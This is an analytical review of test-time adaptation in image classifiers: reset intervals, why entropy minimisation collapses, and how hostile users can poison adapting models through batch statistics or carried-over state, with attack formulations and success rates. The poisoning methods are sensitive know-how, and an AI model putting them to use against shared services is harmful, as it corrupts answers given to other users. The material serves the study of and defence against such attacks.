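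TAPT's 1.7-point gain on ImageNet is too large to be luck in the choice of pictures, since the standard error is about 0.2 points with 50,000 pictures and an accuracy near 50%. The 0.06-point gain on the other ten datasets could be chance, because the standard error there is also about 0.2 points. TAPT's main results, with the usual reset after every image, also average 47.91% on those datasets, the same as the peak at N = 2 and 4.

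Other changes raised accuracy as much as a longer reset interval did, without linking one user's input to another's. In the TAPT supplement, lengthening the prompts from two vectors to four raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.92% to 53.36%, twice the gain from N = 32. Increasing TAME's gradient steps per picture from one to four raised its average over the eleven datasets from 51.6% to 53.1% at the 1/255 budget and from 18.3% to 28.8% at 4/255. Extra steps take more computing time, which carrying the prompts forward does not, and the experimenters could measure the effect of prompt length only because they had the correct labels.

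### Why only on ImageNet?

One possible explanation is that the alignment statistics came from ImageNet. Satellite pictures, for example, have some features outside ImageNet's range because fields and rivers look different from dogs and teapots, and the loss pulls those features towards that range anyway. One such step may do little harm, but thirty without a reset could move the prompts a long way towards ImageNet and away from the satellite pictures. On ImageNet itself, the same steps all push in a useful direction.

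This explanation fits TAME's results on ImageNet, where alignment alone reached 57.63%, entropy alone 30.46%, and the two together 61.70%. TAPT's results are evidence against it. With a reset after every image, TAPT raised robust accuracy on satellite pictures from 10.0% to 36.2%, a larger gain than on textures or aircraft, so the ImageNet statistics did not stop a single step from helping. Nobody has tested the explanation. A direct test would swap in statistics from another dataset and see whether the gain changed accordingly.

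The starting prompts are another possible explanation, since the developer also trained those on ImageNet. The order of the images could be part of the explanation too. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so a stream that went through them class by class would put one or two classes in each block of 32. A prompt that had drifted towards "goldfish" would then be right again on the next picture, and carrying it forward would look better than it should. Order alone cannot explain the contrast with the other datasets, though, because they would also have had runs of one class, from about 24 pictures in Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, to 810 in the satellite set.

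TAME's reset table covers only ImageNet, so its "consistent improvement" comes from the one dataset where TAPT had also improved with longer reset intervals. For the other ten datasets, the only evidence is from TAPT, which did as well with N = 1 as with any longer interval. This is a reason to reset after every image even if the operator is not worried about poisoning.

### The collapse without a reset

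With no reset, both defences ended up worse than no defence. TAPT classified 0.48% of the attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 1.4% for ordinary CLIP and about 24% for TAPT's own starting prompts. On the other ten datasets it scored 3.79%, against 4.8% for ordinary CLIP. Random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet and, by the class counts Kim and Um list, about 2.1% on average over the other ten. The accumulated updates had removed the robustness that the developer trained into the prompts.

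The totals also show roughly how early this happened. On 50,000 pictures, 0.48% is 240 correct answers. A model still right half the time would get that many in the first 480 pictures, so TAPT cannot have kept its normal accuracy for longer than that, about 1% of the stream. TAME's 0.14% is 70 correct answers, which would take about 113 pictures at its usual accuracy. Yet TAME still had its full accuracy between the 17th and 32nd pictures after a reset.

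The papers tested no reset interval between 32 images and the whole stream, which is the range where the model fails. Intervals of 64, 128 and 256 would have shown whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly, and how much margin N = 32 leaves before the model fails. Much longer intervals would have been useless here, although they can suit other methods. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which used a different method in a long-term setting, tried fixed intervals from 1,000 to 50,000 images and got its best result at 20,000.

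A block average could also hide rare failures. At N = 32, the ImageNet stream contains more than 1,500 blocks, and a failure in one block can spoil at most 32 answers before the next reset, whereas the run without resets was a single sequence. The papers report no repeated runs or other orderings, so they do not show whether 480 pictures is typical or an unlucky early stretch brought the collapse forward.

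### Did the attack cause the collapse?

Wang and colleagues blame adversarial inputs, but they did not run the control, a stream of unaltered pictures with no reset. *DynaPrompt* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar experiment with TPT, the prompt-tuning method that TAPT extends. Like TAPT, TPT makes 64 views, keeps the most confident 10% and takes one entropy step, but it has no alignment terms and starts from the plain words "a photo of a". The test set was ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

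TPT, a closely related method, scored 54.77% with a reset after every picture. Without resets it scored 6.96%, even though no attacker was present. Its accuracy started about level with that of the resetting version and fell to near zero. When the experimenters used the true labels to skip every update that followed a wrong prediction, the version without resets scored 59.38%, higher than the version with resets.

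The comparison with TAPT is imperfect, because Xiao and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher. But in both streams, the model got about half the pictures wrong even when it was reset after each one. An attacked stream may destabilise the model mainly because it causes many wrong predictions. The reset tables cannot separate this from any special effect of adversarial inputs, and they omit milder streams. Both tables report only robust accuracy, with every picture attacked. In most deployments, most pictures would be unaltered, and neither paper reports clean accuracy for the longer intervals.

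Both papers cite the risk of poisoning in favour of N = 1, but their experiments did not measure it. The attacker altered each picture to make the model misclassify that same picture, and any harm to the prompts, and so to later answers, was a side effect. A poisoner would choose inputs for their effect on the prompts, regardless of how the model classified them. The supplement to *TAPT* tests a stronger attack, which works against the alignment loss as well as CLIP's scores and cuts the eleven-dataset average to 46.3%, but it also targets only the picture it alters.

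To measure poisoning, an experiment would need to mix a few hostile inputs into a stream of other people's unaltered pictures and score only the unaltered ones. Deliberate poisoning could be much worse than the collapse in these tables, since the inputs would be designed to poison the model. It could also be milder, because the attacker in these runs controlled every input, which a real attacker would rarely do.

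## Why can a model that is never reset collapse when nobody attacks it?

As TPT's collapse on unaltered photographs showed, a model that is never reset can fail without an attacker, because its own mistakes can build on each other. Suppose fog makes some dogs look like cats to a classifier. Without labels to correct it, an entropy-lowering update strengthens the guess "cat" for those pictures. The update changes parameters that all pictures share, so it also raises the cat score of later pictures. The model then labels some dogs as cats that it would have classified correctly before, and the next update strengthens those guesses too. This loop is called error accumulation, and a reset breaks it.

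### Low entropy without right answers

Entropy measures confidence, not correctness, so very different sets of answers can have the same entropy, as *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out. With 100 pictures and ten classes, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label the pictures with zero entropy. One of these labelings is correct, and ten of them put every picture in the same class.

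Those ten are easy to reach by pushing a few shared parameters far enough in one direction. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes another shortcut, scaling up all the scores, which lowers the entropy without changing any answer.

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) proves two results about this kind of collapse for models like CLIP. First, if all the pictures in a batch get identical predictions, every optimum of entropy minimisation puts all the probability on one class. If the predictions differ, the correct labelling is also an optimum. Second, once the model ranks the same class first for every picture, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−mean entropy). Lowering the mean entropy to 0.5 therefore forces that average to at least about 61%, and lowering it to 0.1 forces it to at least 90%.

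### A small bias over six updates

Take a classifier that gives each picture a score z and computes the probability of "cat" as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Cat pictures score +1 and dog pictures −1, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 73% in both cases. Adaptation can change only a shift b, which the model adds to every score. Fog has already moved b from 0 to 0.2. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z × p × (1 − p), so one step of gradient descent with step size 5 is

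new b = b + 5 × average of z × p × (1 − p)

where each z includes the current b. Cat pictures push b up and dog pictures pull it down. At the start the cats score 1.2 and push with a strength of 0.213, while the dogs score −0.8 and pull with 0.171. The cats win slightly, and b rises to 0.31.

| Updates | b | Probability of "cat" for cat pictures | Probability of "cat" for dog pictures | Mean entropy | Accuracy |
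|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 77% | 31% | 0.58 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 79% | 33% | 0.58 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 81% | 37% | 0.57 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 85% | 43% | 0.55 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 89% | 52% | 0.52 | 50% |
| 6 | 2.45 | 97% | 81% | 0.31 | 50% |

The model classifies every picture correctly at first, but after the fourth update it classifies them all as cats. The entropy falls at every step, so an operator who monitored only the entropy would think the model was improving. Halving the step size delays the failure from the fourth update to the seventh but does not prevent it. Recovery is unlikely because p × (1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the scores grow, which leaves almost no gradient to move b back.

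The same rule can also correct a bias. If the pictures score ±2 (88% confidence), b falls from 0.20 to about 0.03 in six updates. The push z × p × (1 − p) is strongest at a score of about ±1.54, or 82% confidence. When scores lie beyond that point, the bias moves the dogs closer to it, so they lower b more than the cats raise it. The cats have the larger effect when scores lie below that point, and b grows. Even with scores of ±2, b keeps growing if it starts above about 1.6.

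### Where the first bias comes from

Real models show both outcomes. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify tissue images from one hospital as "normal" or "tumour", then adapted it to images from other hospitals. They also adapted an ImageNet network to foggy photographs. The table shows how often each model predicted one class before and after entropy minimisation.

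| Test images | Predicted class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Nielen and colleagues conclude that the shift creates the bias and adaptation amplifies it. On their account, the shift moves the features of some tumours across a decision boundary that adaptation leaves fixed, and entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group instead of separating it. Fog plausibly resembles the steam around a geyser. The three cases are illustrations, but the adapted model did no better than chance on many hospital pairs. To test their explanation, Nielen and colleagues gave images from over-predicted classes less weight in the update. No hospital pair then collapsed, which is good evidence that the bias drives the failure.

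Kang and Guo found a similar starting point in models like CLIP, where corruption packs the features of different images closer together. Severe Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between two images' features from 0.79 to 0.92. Across 15 corruptions, those that packed features more tightly also lowered accuracy more before any adaptation (correlation 0.91). TENT collapsed on six of the seven such models they tested. On the corruptions where it collapsed, it assigned 61% to 96% of the stream to one class, depending on the model.

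In their theory, tight packing alone also makes every image rank the same class first, but that describes an extreme case. An average cosine of 0.92 puts a typical image about 0.29 from the common direction, so the proof would apply only if one caption led all others by more than 0.57 in cosine. The gap in the earlier cat-and-dog example was 0.03. On the corruptions where TENT collapsed, unadapted CLIP still classified 43.7% of ten-class images correctly, so it cannot have ranked the same class first for every image.

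### Small batches, mixed shifts and class order

Some streams cause trouble even when the model starts with little bias. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced part of the trouble to batch normalisation. Images that arrive one at a time or in runs of one class distort its statistics, and a mean computed from foggy, blurred and noisy images together fits none of them. They ran TENT on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with three networks, which use batch, group and layer normalisation respectively. Group and layer normalisation do not depend on the batch. Each cell gives accuracy without adaptation, then with TENT.

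| Stream | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by class | 18.0% → 2.1% | 30.6% → 22.0% | 29.9% → 47.3% |
| Fifteen corruptions mixed | 18.0% → 2.3% | 30.6% → 13.4% | 29.9% → 16.5% |
| One image per batch | 18.0% → 0.1% | 30.6% → 21.5% | 29.9% → 47.7% |

Changing the normalisation helps but does not prevent every collapse, and average accuracy can hide the failures that remain. The layer-normalised network gained 17 points on average on the class-sorted stream, yet its accuracy on one kind of noise fell from 6.7% to 1.4%. The outcome also depends on how severe the corruption is. On mixed corruptions at the middle severity, the same network's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.2%.

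To explain the remaining failures, Niu and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient while TENT adapted the group-normalised network to Gaussian noise. At the middle severity, the gradient stayed steady. At the highest severity, it jumped, then fell almost to zero as the model began to put every image in one class. They concluded that a few noisy images with large gradients destabilise the model. Their method, SAR, therefore skips images whose entropy exceeds 2.76, 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes. On the class-sorted stream, this filter alone raised average accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7% with group normalisation and from 47.6% to 53.1% with layer normalisation.

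The filter's success supports the diagnosis, but the jump in the gradient is weaker evidence. The two-class example above contains no noisy pictures, yet its average gradient still grows almost eightfold, from 0.021 to 0.163, before vanishing. A spike can therefore be a result of the feedback loop as well as its trigger. Filtering alone also left some failures, such as the group-normalised network in fog, which still got only 2.4% right. Its accuracy recovered to 49.3% only when SAR also steered the parameters towards regions where small changes to them barely affect the entropy.

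### Why the method helps before it harms

The loop alone doesn't explain why entropy minimisation can help. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied this by running TENT for 50,000 steps on several sets of corrupted ImageNet pictures. They tracked the embeddings, the feature vectors that the network's last layer turns into class scores. They measured how tightly the embeddings cluster, using the silhouette score, and how far the cluster centres lie from the average embeddings of ordinary ImageNet pictures in each class.

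Clustering of the embeddings improved in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed near the ordinary class averages, and tighter clustering went with larger accuracy gains (correlation 0.70). Later the clusters drifted away from those averages, and greater drift went with greater accuracy losses (correlation −0.79). TENT does not change the last layer, so an embedding that has moved far from the region that layer assigns to its class can be mislabelled even if its cluster is tight. How long accuracy rose varied with the data. These are correlations across datasets, and the cluster analysis covered only 16 broad classes, about a fifth of the images.

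Another of their experiments complicates the idea that wrong guesses cause the damage. The group adapted a network only to noisy pictures that it had initially misclassified. Its accuracy on other pictures still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when it adapted to all the noisy pictures. When they used only pictures whose true class was not among the network's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.88 points.

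Scattered mistakes may therefore do little harm, perhaps because pictures that belong together still move together. Mistakes that favour the same class, like the geysers, are more dangerous. *DynaPrompt*, by contrast, found that skipping the updates that followed wrong predictions prevented TPT's collapse. Both results can hold because *The Entropy Enigma* removed pictures only in a run of 1,000 steps, when adaptation was still helping, while TPT updated on one picture at a time over a stream of 7,500.

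### When errors spread and when they settle

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023), the retitled version of the paper on recurring environments mentioned earlier, studies a model simple enough to analyse. Inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class. It labels each new batch of ten, then moves each estimate 5% of the way towards the inputs it gave that label. To imitate a difficult stream, Hoang, Vo and Do flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels to class 0 at every step.

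The estimates stayed accurate without flipped labels, but with them the class-0 mean drifted towards class 1 until one cluster covered all the data and the classifier labelled everything 0. The theory predicts that the drift ends at a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, the mean and variance of the two classes combined.

Let d be the distance from the estimated class-0 mean to the true class-1 mean, D the true distance between the classes, α the update rate, p₀ the share of class 0 in the stream, and ε the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Hoang and colleagues proved that

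change in d per step ≤ α × p₀ × (D − d/(1 − ε))

At the start d = D = 2, so any ε above zero makes the right-hand side negative and d shrinks. But if ε stays at 10%, the right-hand side reaches zero at d = 1.8, and the bound no longer forces any drift. A constant 10% error rate can therefore shift the estimate to 0.2 and leave it there. Collapse requires ε to keep rising as d falls, which happens when each shift in the estimate causes more mislabelling. The experimenters supplied the first errors by hand, so the model describes how errors spread but not where they begin.

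In the formula, collapse depends on the update rate, the class mix, the distance between the classes and the error rate. The effect of distance also appeared in a real network. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a method designed for streams with runs of the same class, through the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 20 times without a reset. Its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, passing the frozen network's 43.5% on the seventh. By the end, the model labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane", which means that classes with similar features had merged.

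### Error accumulation, forgetting and a stale state

Accuracy can also fall after a long stream for reasons other than the feedback loop. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes error accumulation from forgetting, in which long adaptation erases what the network learned in training. A third possible cause is a stale state, such as one still adapted to fog after the fog has lifted.

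The three problems differ in what triggers them and whether they go away. A stale state appears only after the shift changes, and new images can correct it, as happened with the running mean in the earlier example. Forgetting shows up when the model returns to ordinary images and does worse on them than the frozen network. Error accumulation can happen without a change of shift or a return to ordinary images. For example, TENT collapsed on foggy ImageNet images after a few hundred batches, while the corruption stayed the same.

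In practice, forgetting and a stale state overlap. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran TENT through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in one pass. On brightened images, which are easy for the frozen network, TENT's error rate was 12.2% without resets and 7.9% with a reset at each new corruption, compared with 9.3% for the frozen network. Forgetting would explain the higher error rate without resets, but so would a state still adapted to the fog images that came just before.

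Their driving test separates the causes better. It ran a network that labels every pixel of a street scene through images of fog, night, rain and snow ten times. The table shows how well the network's labels overlapped with the true regions.

| Condition | Frozen | TENT, round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| Night | 40.3% | 40.2% | 36.3% | 32.8% | 29.8% |

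Fog followed snow in every round after the first, so a model still adapted to snow should have lowered accuracy on fog by about the same amount each time. The continuing fall from round 4 to round 10 must come from damage that builds up, whether through errors, forgetting or both.

### A stream without a collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha tested TENT for collapse and found none. They ran it for 256 batches without a reset, on a stream that cycled through six severe corruptions, 32 batches at a time. The running average of accuracy showed no sustained decline. Accuracy rose by two points when Gaussian noise returned, and from 86.52% to 86.67% on motion blur.

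The stream was short. The paper does not state its batch size, but the reported percentages match blocks of 2,048 images, which implies 64 images per batch and about 16,400 in total. Longer streams gave different results, as these accuracies from other runs without resets show:

| Stream | Classes | Frozen | Statistics re-measured per batch | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 15 severe corruptions once each | 10 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
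| CIFAR-10-C, severity rising and falling | 10 | 75.2% | 86.3% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 15 severe corruptions once each | 100 | 53.6% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| Changing ImageNet corruptions, easy | 1,000 | 34.1% | 42.6% | 3.9% |
| Changing ImageNet corruptions, medium | 1,000 | 17.3% | 27.9% | 1.4% |

The CIFAR rows come from Wang, Fink and colleagues. The last two rows come from Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *RDumb*, uses streams of 7.5 million images in which the corruptions change gradually while the difficulty stays constant. The CIFAR-10-C runs used the same network type, optimiser and learning rate as Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, so none of those explains the difference. In the first row, TENT beat the re-measured statistics on the first three corruptions (30,000 images) but did worse on ten of the remaining twelve. The second stream has nine blocks for every one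 in the first, and TENT ended up worse than the frozen network on it.

Stream length cannot be the only factor, because a few hundred batches were enough for the fog collapse on ImageNet. Difficulty matters too. ETA, a version of TENT that skips unreliable and repetitive images, averaged 41.4% accuracy on the easy ImageNet streams and 1.1% on medium ones of the same length. In TENT's original paper, on a hard shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, TENT raised the error from the frozen network's 71.3% to 79.8%. By contrast, in the 256-batch stream, the re-measured statistics alone gave 72% accuracy on Gaussian noise and 86% on motion blur, so most of the guesses that TENT strengthened were right.

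A method can also look stable for a long time before it fails. In Hoang and colleagues' test on ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error stayed below the frozen network's 82.0% for ten passes, then reached 96.5% on the twelfth.

The order in which classes arrive can damage a model almost immediately. CoTTA, Wang, Fink and colleagues' method, averages its predictions and restores some weights to limit drift. Its error rate was 16.2% on their CIFAR-10-C stream. On Hoang and colleagues' version, where images of the same class arrive in runs, its error rate was 82.2% on the first pass. Guha Majumdar and Saha's design does not sort the images by class.

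The learning rate is the least tested factor. In Hoang and colleagues' bound, the drift per step is proportional to the update rate, and in the two-class example a smaller step delayed the failure but did not prevent it. None of these experiments varied the learning rate alone over a long stream, so they cannot show whether a low enough rate would prevent collapse or only delay it past the end of the test.

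## How can one user's inputs damage the answers given to others?

The collapses described so far happened without an attacker. A hostile user can cause similar damage on purpose by sending a deployed model inputs chosen to corrupt its adaptation. Other people then get wrong answers on unaltered inputs, a failure that one user's inputs cannot cause in a frozen model.

### Evasion, training-data poisoning and test-time poisoning

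Consider a website that identifies mushrooms from photographs, and an attacker who wants it to label a death cap as edible.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the photograph of the death cap itself, making it an adversarial example. Other users' answers don't change, and a user whose photograph the attacker can't alter is safe. All the attacks on TAPT and TAME described earlier were evasion attacks.

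In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds doctored pictures to a model's training data. The trained model can then misidentify a photograph that nobody has altered. But the attacker has to reach the data before training, and a developer can prevent the attack by using only trusted sources and guarding the data.

Test-time poisoning also harms users whose pictures nobody has altered, and the attacker needs only the ability to upload pictures, which every user has. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual setting as a shared service that adapts to batches containing pictures from the attacker and from other users.

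Cong and colleagues give several reasons why poisoning should be harder at test time than during training. A training run passes over each poisoned picture many times, while an adapting model usually updates on it once. Most methods change only a small part of the network. Other users' inputs also keep changing the model while the attack is under way.

### How the damage travels

One user's inputs can affect another user's answers in two ways. They can change the normalisation statistics shared by all inputs in a batch, or they can change parameters or running statistics that the model keeps and uses for later inputs.

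When users' images are normalised in the same batch, a few images can do a lot of damage because the statistics include a standard deviation as well as a mean. Suppose a batch holds 200 foggy images, and one signal in the network has mean 5 and standard deviation 1 across them. An attacker replaces ten of the images with pictures that each produce a value of 25. The mean rises from 5 to 6, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 4.5. The normalised value of an ordinary image at 7 falls from 2.0 to 0.22, and that of an image at 4 moves from −1.0 to −0.45. By controlling 5% of the batch, the attacker has shrunk the differences between everyone else's images more than fourfold.

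Which routes are open depends on the method:

| Method | Shared within a batch | Carried to later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics re-measured on each batch | means and variances | nothing |
| TENT | means and variances | scales and shifts |
| DUA (one image at a time) | nothing | running means and variances |
| Online test-time training (one image at a time) | nothing | feature extractor |
| MEMO | nothing | nothing |

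One user's inputs can immediately damage the answers given to others in the same batch. If the model re-measures its statistics on every batch, this damage ends with that batch. Inputs can also damage the state the model carries forward, which affects later users until the damage fades, later updates undo it or the operator resets the model. Resetting between batches therefore prevents only the carried-over damage, and processing one image at a time prevents only the damage within a batch.

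### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues built the Distribution Invading Attack mainly around the batch route. Call the attacker's images M and the other users' images B. The attacker picks one image x from B and a wrong label y′ for it, then solves

choose M to minimise L(f(x; s(M ∪ B)), y′)

Here s(M ∪ B) is the state of the model after it has adapted to the whole batch, and the loss L is small when the model gives y′ a high probability. The problem has two levels because the attacker's optimization includes the model's own update. Each candidate set of images leads to a different adapted model, and the attacker searches for the set whose adapted model mislabels x, without changing x itself.

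Training-data poisoning has the same two-level form, but its inner level is a whole training run, whereas here it is a re-measurement of the statistics and usually one gradient step. Wu and colleagues found that leaving the gradient step out of the search made it about ten times faster and generally changed success rates by less than a percentage point. An attacker who leaves it out also does not need to know which adaptation method the operator uses, as long as that method re-measures statistics on each batch.

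They also tried an indiscriminate attack, which aims to raise the error rate on all the other users' images. A stealthy version aims to change the model's prediction for the chosen image, but its objective includes a penalty for any change in accuracy on the rest.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's parameters just before it adapts to the batch, and every other image in that batch. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example. The attacker has no access to the training data, but can use any valid image, however odd it looks. An attacker who cannot see the other images needs a larger number of malicious images to be as effective.

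The tests used batches of 200 images with corruptions of medium severity. In each batch, the experimenters picked one image and one wrong label at random, and counted the attack as a success if the model assigned that label to the image. They ran six adaptation methods, all of which recompute statistics on the batch.

| Benchmark | Malicious images in 200 | Success, re-measured statistics only | Success, TENT | Lowest of the six methods |
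|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |

On ImageNet-C, malicious images making up 5% of the batch flipped the targeted prediction more than 92% of the time, whichever method was used. On CIFAR-10-C, the same share succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Image size may explain part of the gap, since an attacker can set about 50 times as many pixel values in an ImageNet image as in a CIFAR image. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a smaller change may be enough to move an image from one class to another. Wu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

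Wu and colleagues suspected that a network with more batch-normalisation layers gives the attacker more places to interfere. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% of the time on one with 16. With ten malicious images, it succeeded less often on the network with 28 layers (25.9%) than on the one with 16 (41.7%). They therefore limit their conclusion to attackers with enough malicious images.

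The attack's success also depends on the type of corruption. On ImageNet-C, with five malicious images and a model that adapted only by re-measuring its statistics, the attack succeeded on 48% of batches of brightened images and on every batch of out-of-focus ones. Of the corrupted images, networks classify brightened ones best, so their correct labels probably have the largest lead for the attack to overcome.

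TENT's gradient step gave some protection, perhaps because the search for malicious images had ignored it. When Wu and colleagues raised the adaptation learning rate fivefold, the success rate of attacks with five malicious images against TENT on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. But the higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 4 percentage points, and attacks with 20 malicious images still succeeded every time.

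The indiscriminate attack on ImageNet-C used 20 malicious images per batch and raised the error rate on the other 180 from 47.8% to 79.0% with re-measured statistics and from 45.5% to 75.0% with TENT. An operator might notice damage on that scale. With the stealthy version, 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C still flipped the chosen prediction in more than 75% of batches while lowering the other users' accuracy by about 2 points.

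### Does adapting to one image at a time avoid the risk?

Wu and colleagues did not test single-image methods. They consider these methods free of the risk, but say that the methods usually perform worse than batch methods because a batch holds more information about the shift.

They are right about the risk for MEMO, their example, because MEMO also restores its parameters after every image. Their conclusion does not hold for every method that processes images one at a time. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues list DUA among the single-image methods that are safe from their attack, and it is, because that attack works through the batch. But DUA carries its running statistics from one image to the next, and Cong and colleagues seriously damaged a DUA model with ten images.

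### Poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

Cong and colleagues studied attacks through the carried state and assumed the attacker has far less information. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or outputs, does not know its architecture, and cannot control when the poisoned images arrive. The attacker does know which adaptation method the operator uses and has some pictures that resemble the training data. The attacker trains a substitute network on those pictures, prepares poisoned images against it, and relies on them also working on the real model. To attack networks trained on CIFAR-10, Cong and colleagues trained the substitutes on shrunken ImageNet pictures that were not in the targets' training set.

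The attacker chooses poisoned images to suit the update rule. Against test-time training, the attacker uses images whose rotation the substitute model gets wrong, so that learning from them distorts the feature extractor. Against TENT, the attacker uses images that make the substitute as uncertain as possible. Attacking DUA requires no substitute, because images with added random noise are enough to disturb its running statistics. The perturbations were large, up to 32/255 per colour value for the images made with a substitute, compared with 1/255 in most of the CLIP experiments.

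Cong and colleagues measured the damage with the same kind of 1,000-image test as in their warm-up experiments, but fed the model poisoned images beforehand instead of benign ones. On CIFAR-10 images with severe glass blur, the frozen network scored 61.9%, while the model using test-time training scored 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and 26.97% after 100. The paper reports a 36.9-point drop over those 100 images, which implies a starting accuracy near 63.9%. That is higher than the frozen network's score, presumably because the model adapts to each test image before classifying it. By the same arithmetic, accuracy was about 25% after 400 poisoned images, so most of the damage came from the first 50.

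The abstract leads with a different result, a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after only ten poisoned images. This result is for DUA, although the introduction attributes it to test-time training. The paper plots it for DUA models, and 76.20% is the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used for DUA on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. The equivalent network for test-time training started at 65.20%. A fall this large is more worrying in one respect when it happens to DUA, because DUA changes less than 1% of a network's parameters and takes no gradient steps. The test images were also unaltered, so users lost 34 points of accuracy even though there was no shift for the model to adapt to.

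TENT was harder than test-time training to damage through the state it carries between inputs. Forty poisoned batches (8,000 images) cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.5 points on foggy images and 15.2 points on images with reduced contrast. RPL, a similar method whose loss function is less sensitive to wrong labels, dropped by 7.7 and 10.1 points. Cong and colleagues attribute the difference between these methods and test-time training to the number of parameters each one updates.

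These figures measure only the effect carried forward by TENT's scales and shifts, because the test images never shared a batch with poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues' indiscriminate attack allows a rough comparison with poisoning within the same batch. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 raised TENT's error on the other 160 by 16.5 points, about as much harm as 8,000 images did when sent beforehand. The comparison favours the same-batch attack because its attacker knew the model and the other images, but Wu and colleagues also used milder corruptions.

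### Benign inputs against poisoned ones

Processing ordinary inputs first made the model slightly harder to poison. With no earlier inputs, 200 poisoned images cut the accuracy of test-time training on blurred images by 37.7 points, compared with 32.8 points after 5,000 benign images.

The 5,000 benign images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned ones then lowered it by 22.6. If the paper measures the loss from the improved level, the model ended about 14 points below where it began. On average, each poisoned image moved accuracy about 130 times as far as each benign one. That ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because gains from benign images level off and the last few thousand probably added little.

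The size of the updates helps explain the imbalance. Cong and colleagues recorded the adaptation loss for 100 benign and 100 poisoned images. It clustered near zero for the benign images and was around 1.5 for the poisoned ones. An image with a loss near zero gives the model little to learn, so it barely changes the parameters.

### Damage and recovery in a running average

The running mean from the earlier examples, which gives each new input a weight of 10%, is the simplest example of how poisoned inputs shift a carried state and how that shift fades. If every benign input has the value 0, every poisoned input has the value 10, and the state starts at 0, then the state after n poisoned inputs in a row is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Each benign input after that multiplies the state by 0.9.

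| Inputs so far | State |
|---|---|
| 1 poisoned | 1.0 |
| 5 poisoned | 4.1 |
| 10 poisoned | 6.5 |
| 10 poisoned, 5 benign | 3.8 |
| 10 poisoned, 10 benign | 2.3 |
| 10 poisoned, 22 benign | 0.64 |

Ten poisoned inputs take the state to 6.5, and 22 benign inputs then bring it down to a tenth of that. A tenfold drop takes 22 benign inputs however large the damage was. If the poisoned inputs had the value 100, the state would reach 65, and 22 benign inputs would bring it down only to 6.5.

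The final state depends heavily on the order of the inputs. If the 22 benign inputs come before the ten poisoned ones instead of after them, the final state is 6.5 rather than 0.64. An attacker can also prevent full recovery by continuing to send poisoned inputs. If one input in five is poisoned, the state settles at around 2.

### Recovery and order in DUA

DUA also keeps a running mean like this, but the weight on each new image shrinks along the stream, so early images have far more influence than late ones. With Cong and colleagues' settings, the weight starts at about 0.1 and decays towards 0.005. Ten poisoned images at the very start make up 55% of the running mean, which helps explain how ten could do so much harm. An attacker who arrives after several hundred other images needs about 160 poisoned images to reach the same share. The small weight also slows recovery. Once it has reached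 0.005, it takes 460 benign images to cut the poisoned share to a tenth of its value. A reset that restores the starting weight as well as the statistics makes the model easy to move again.

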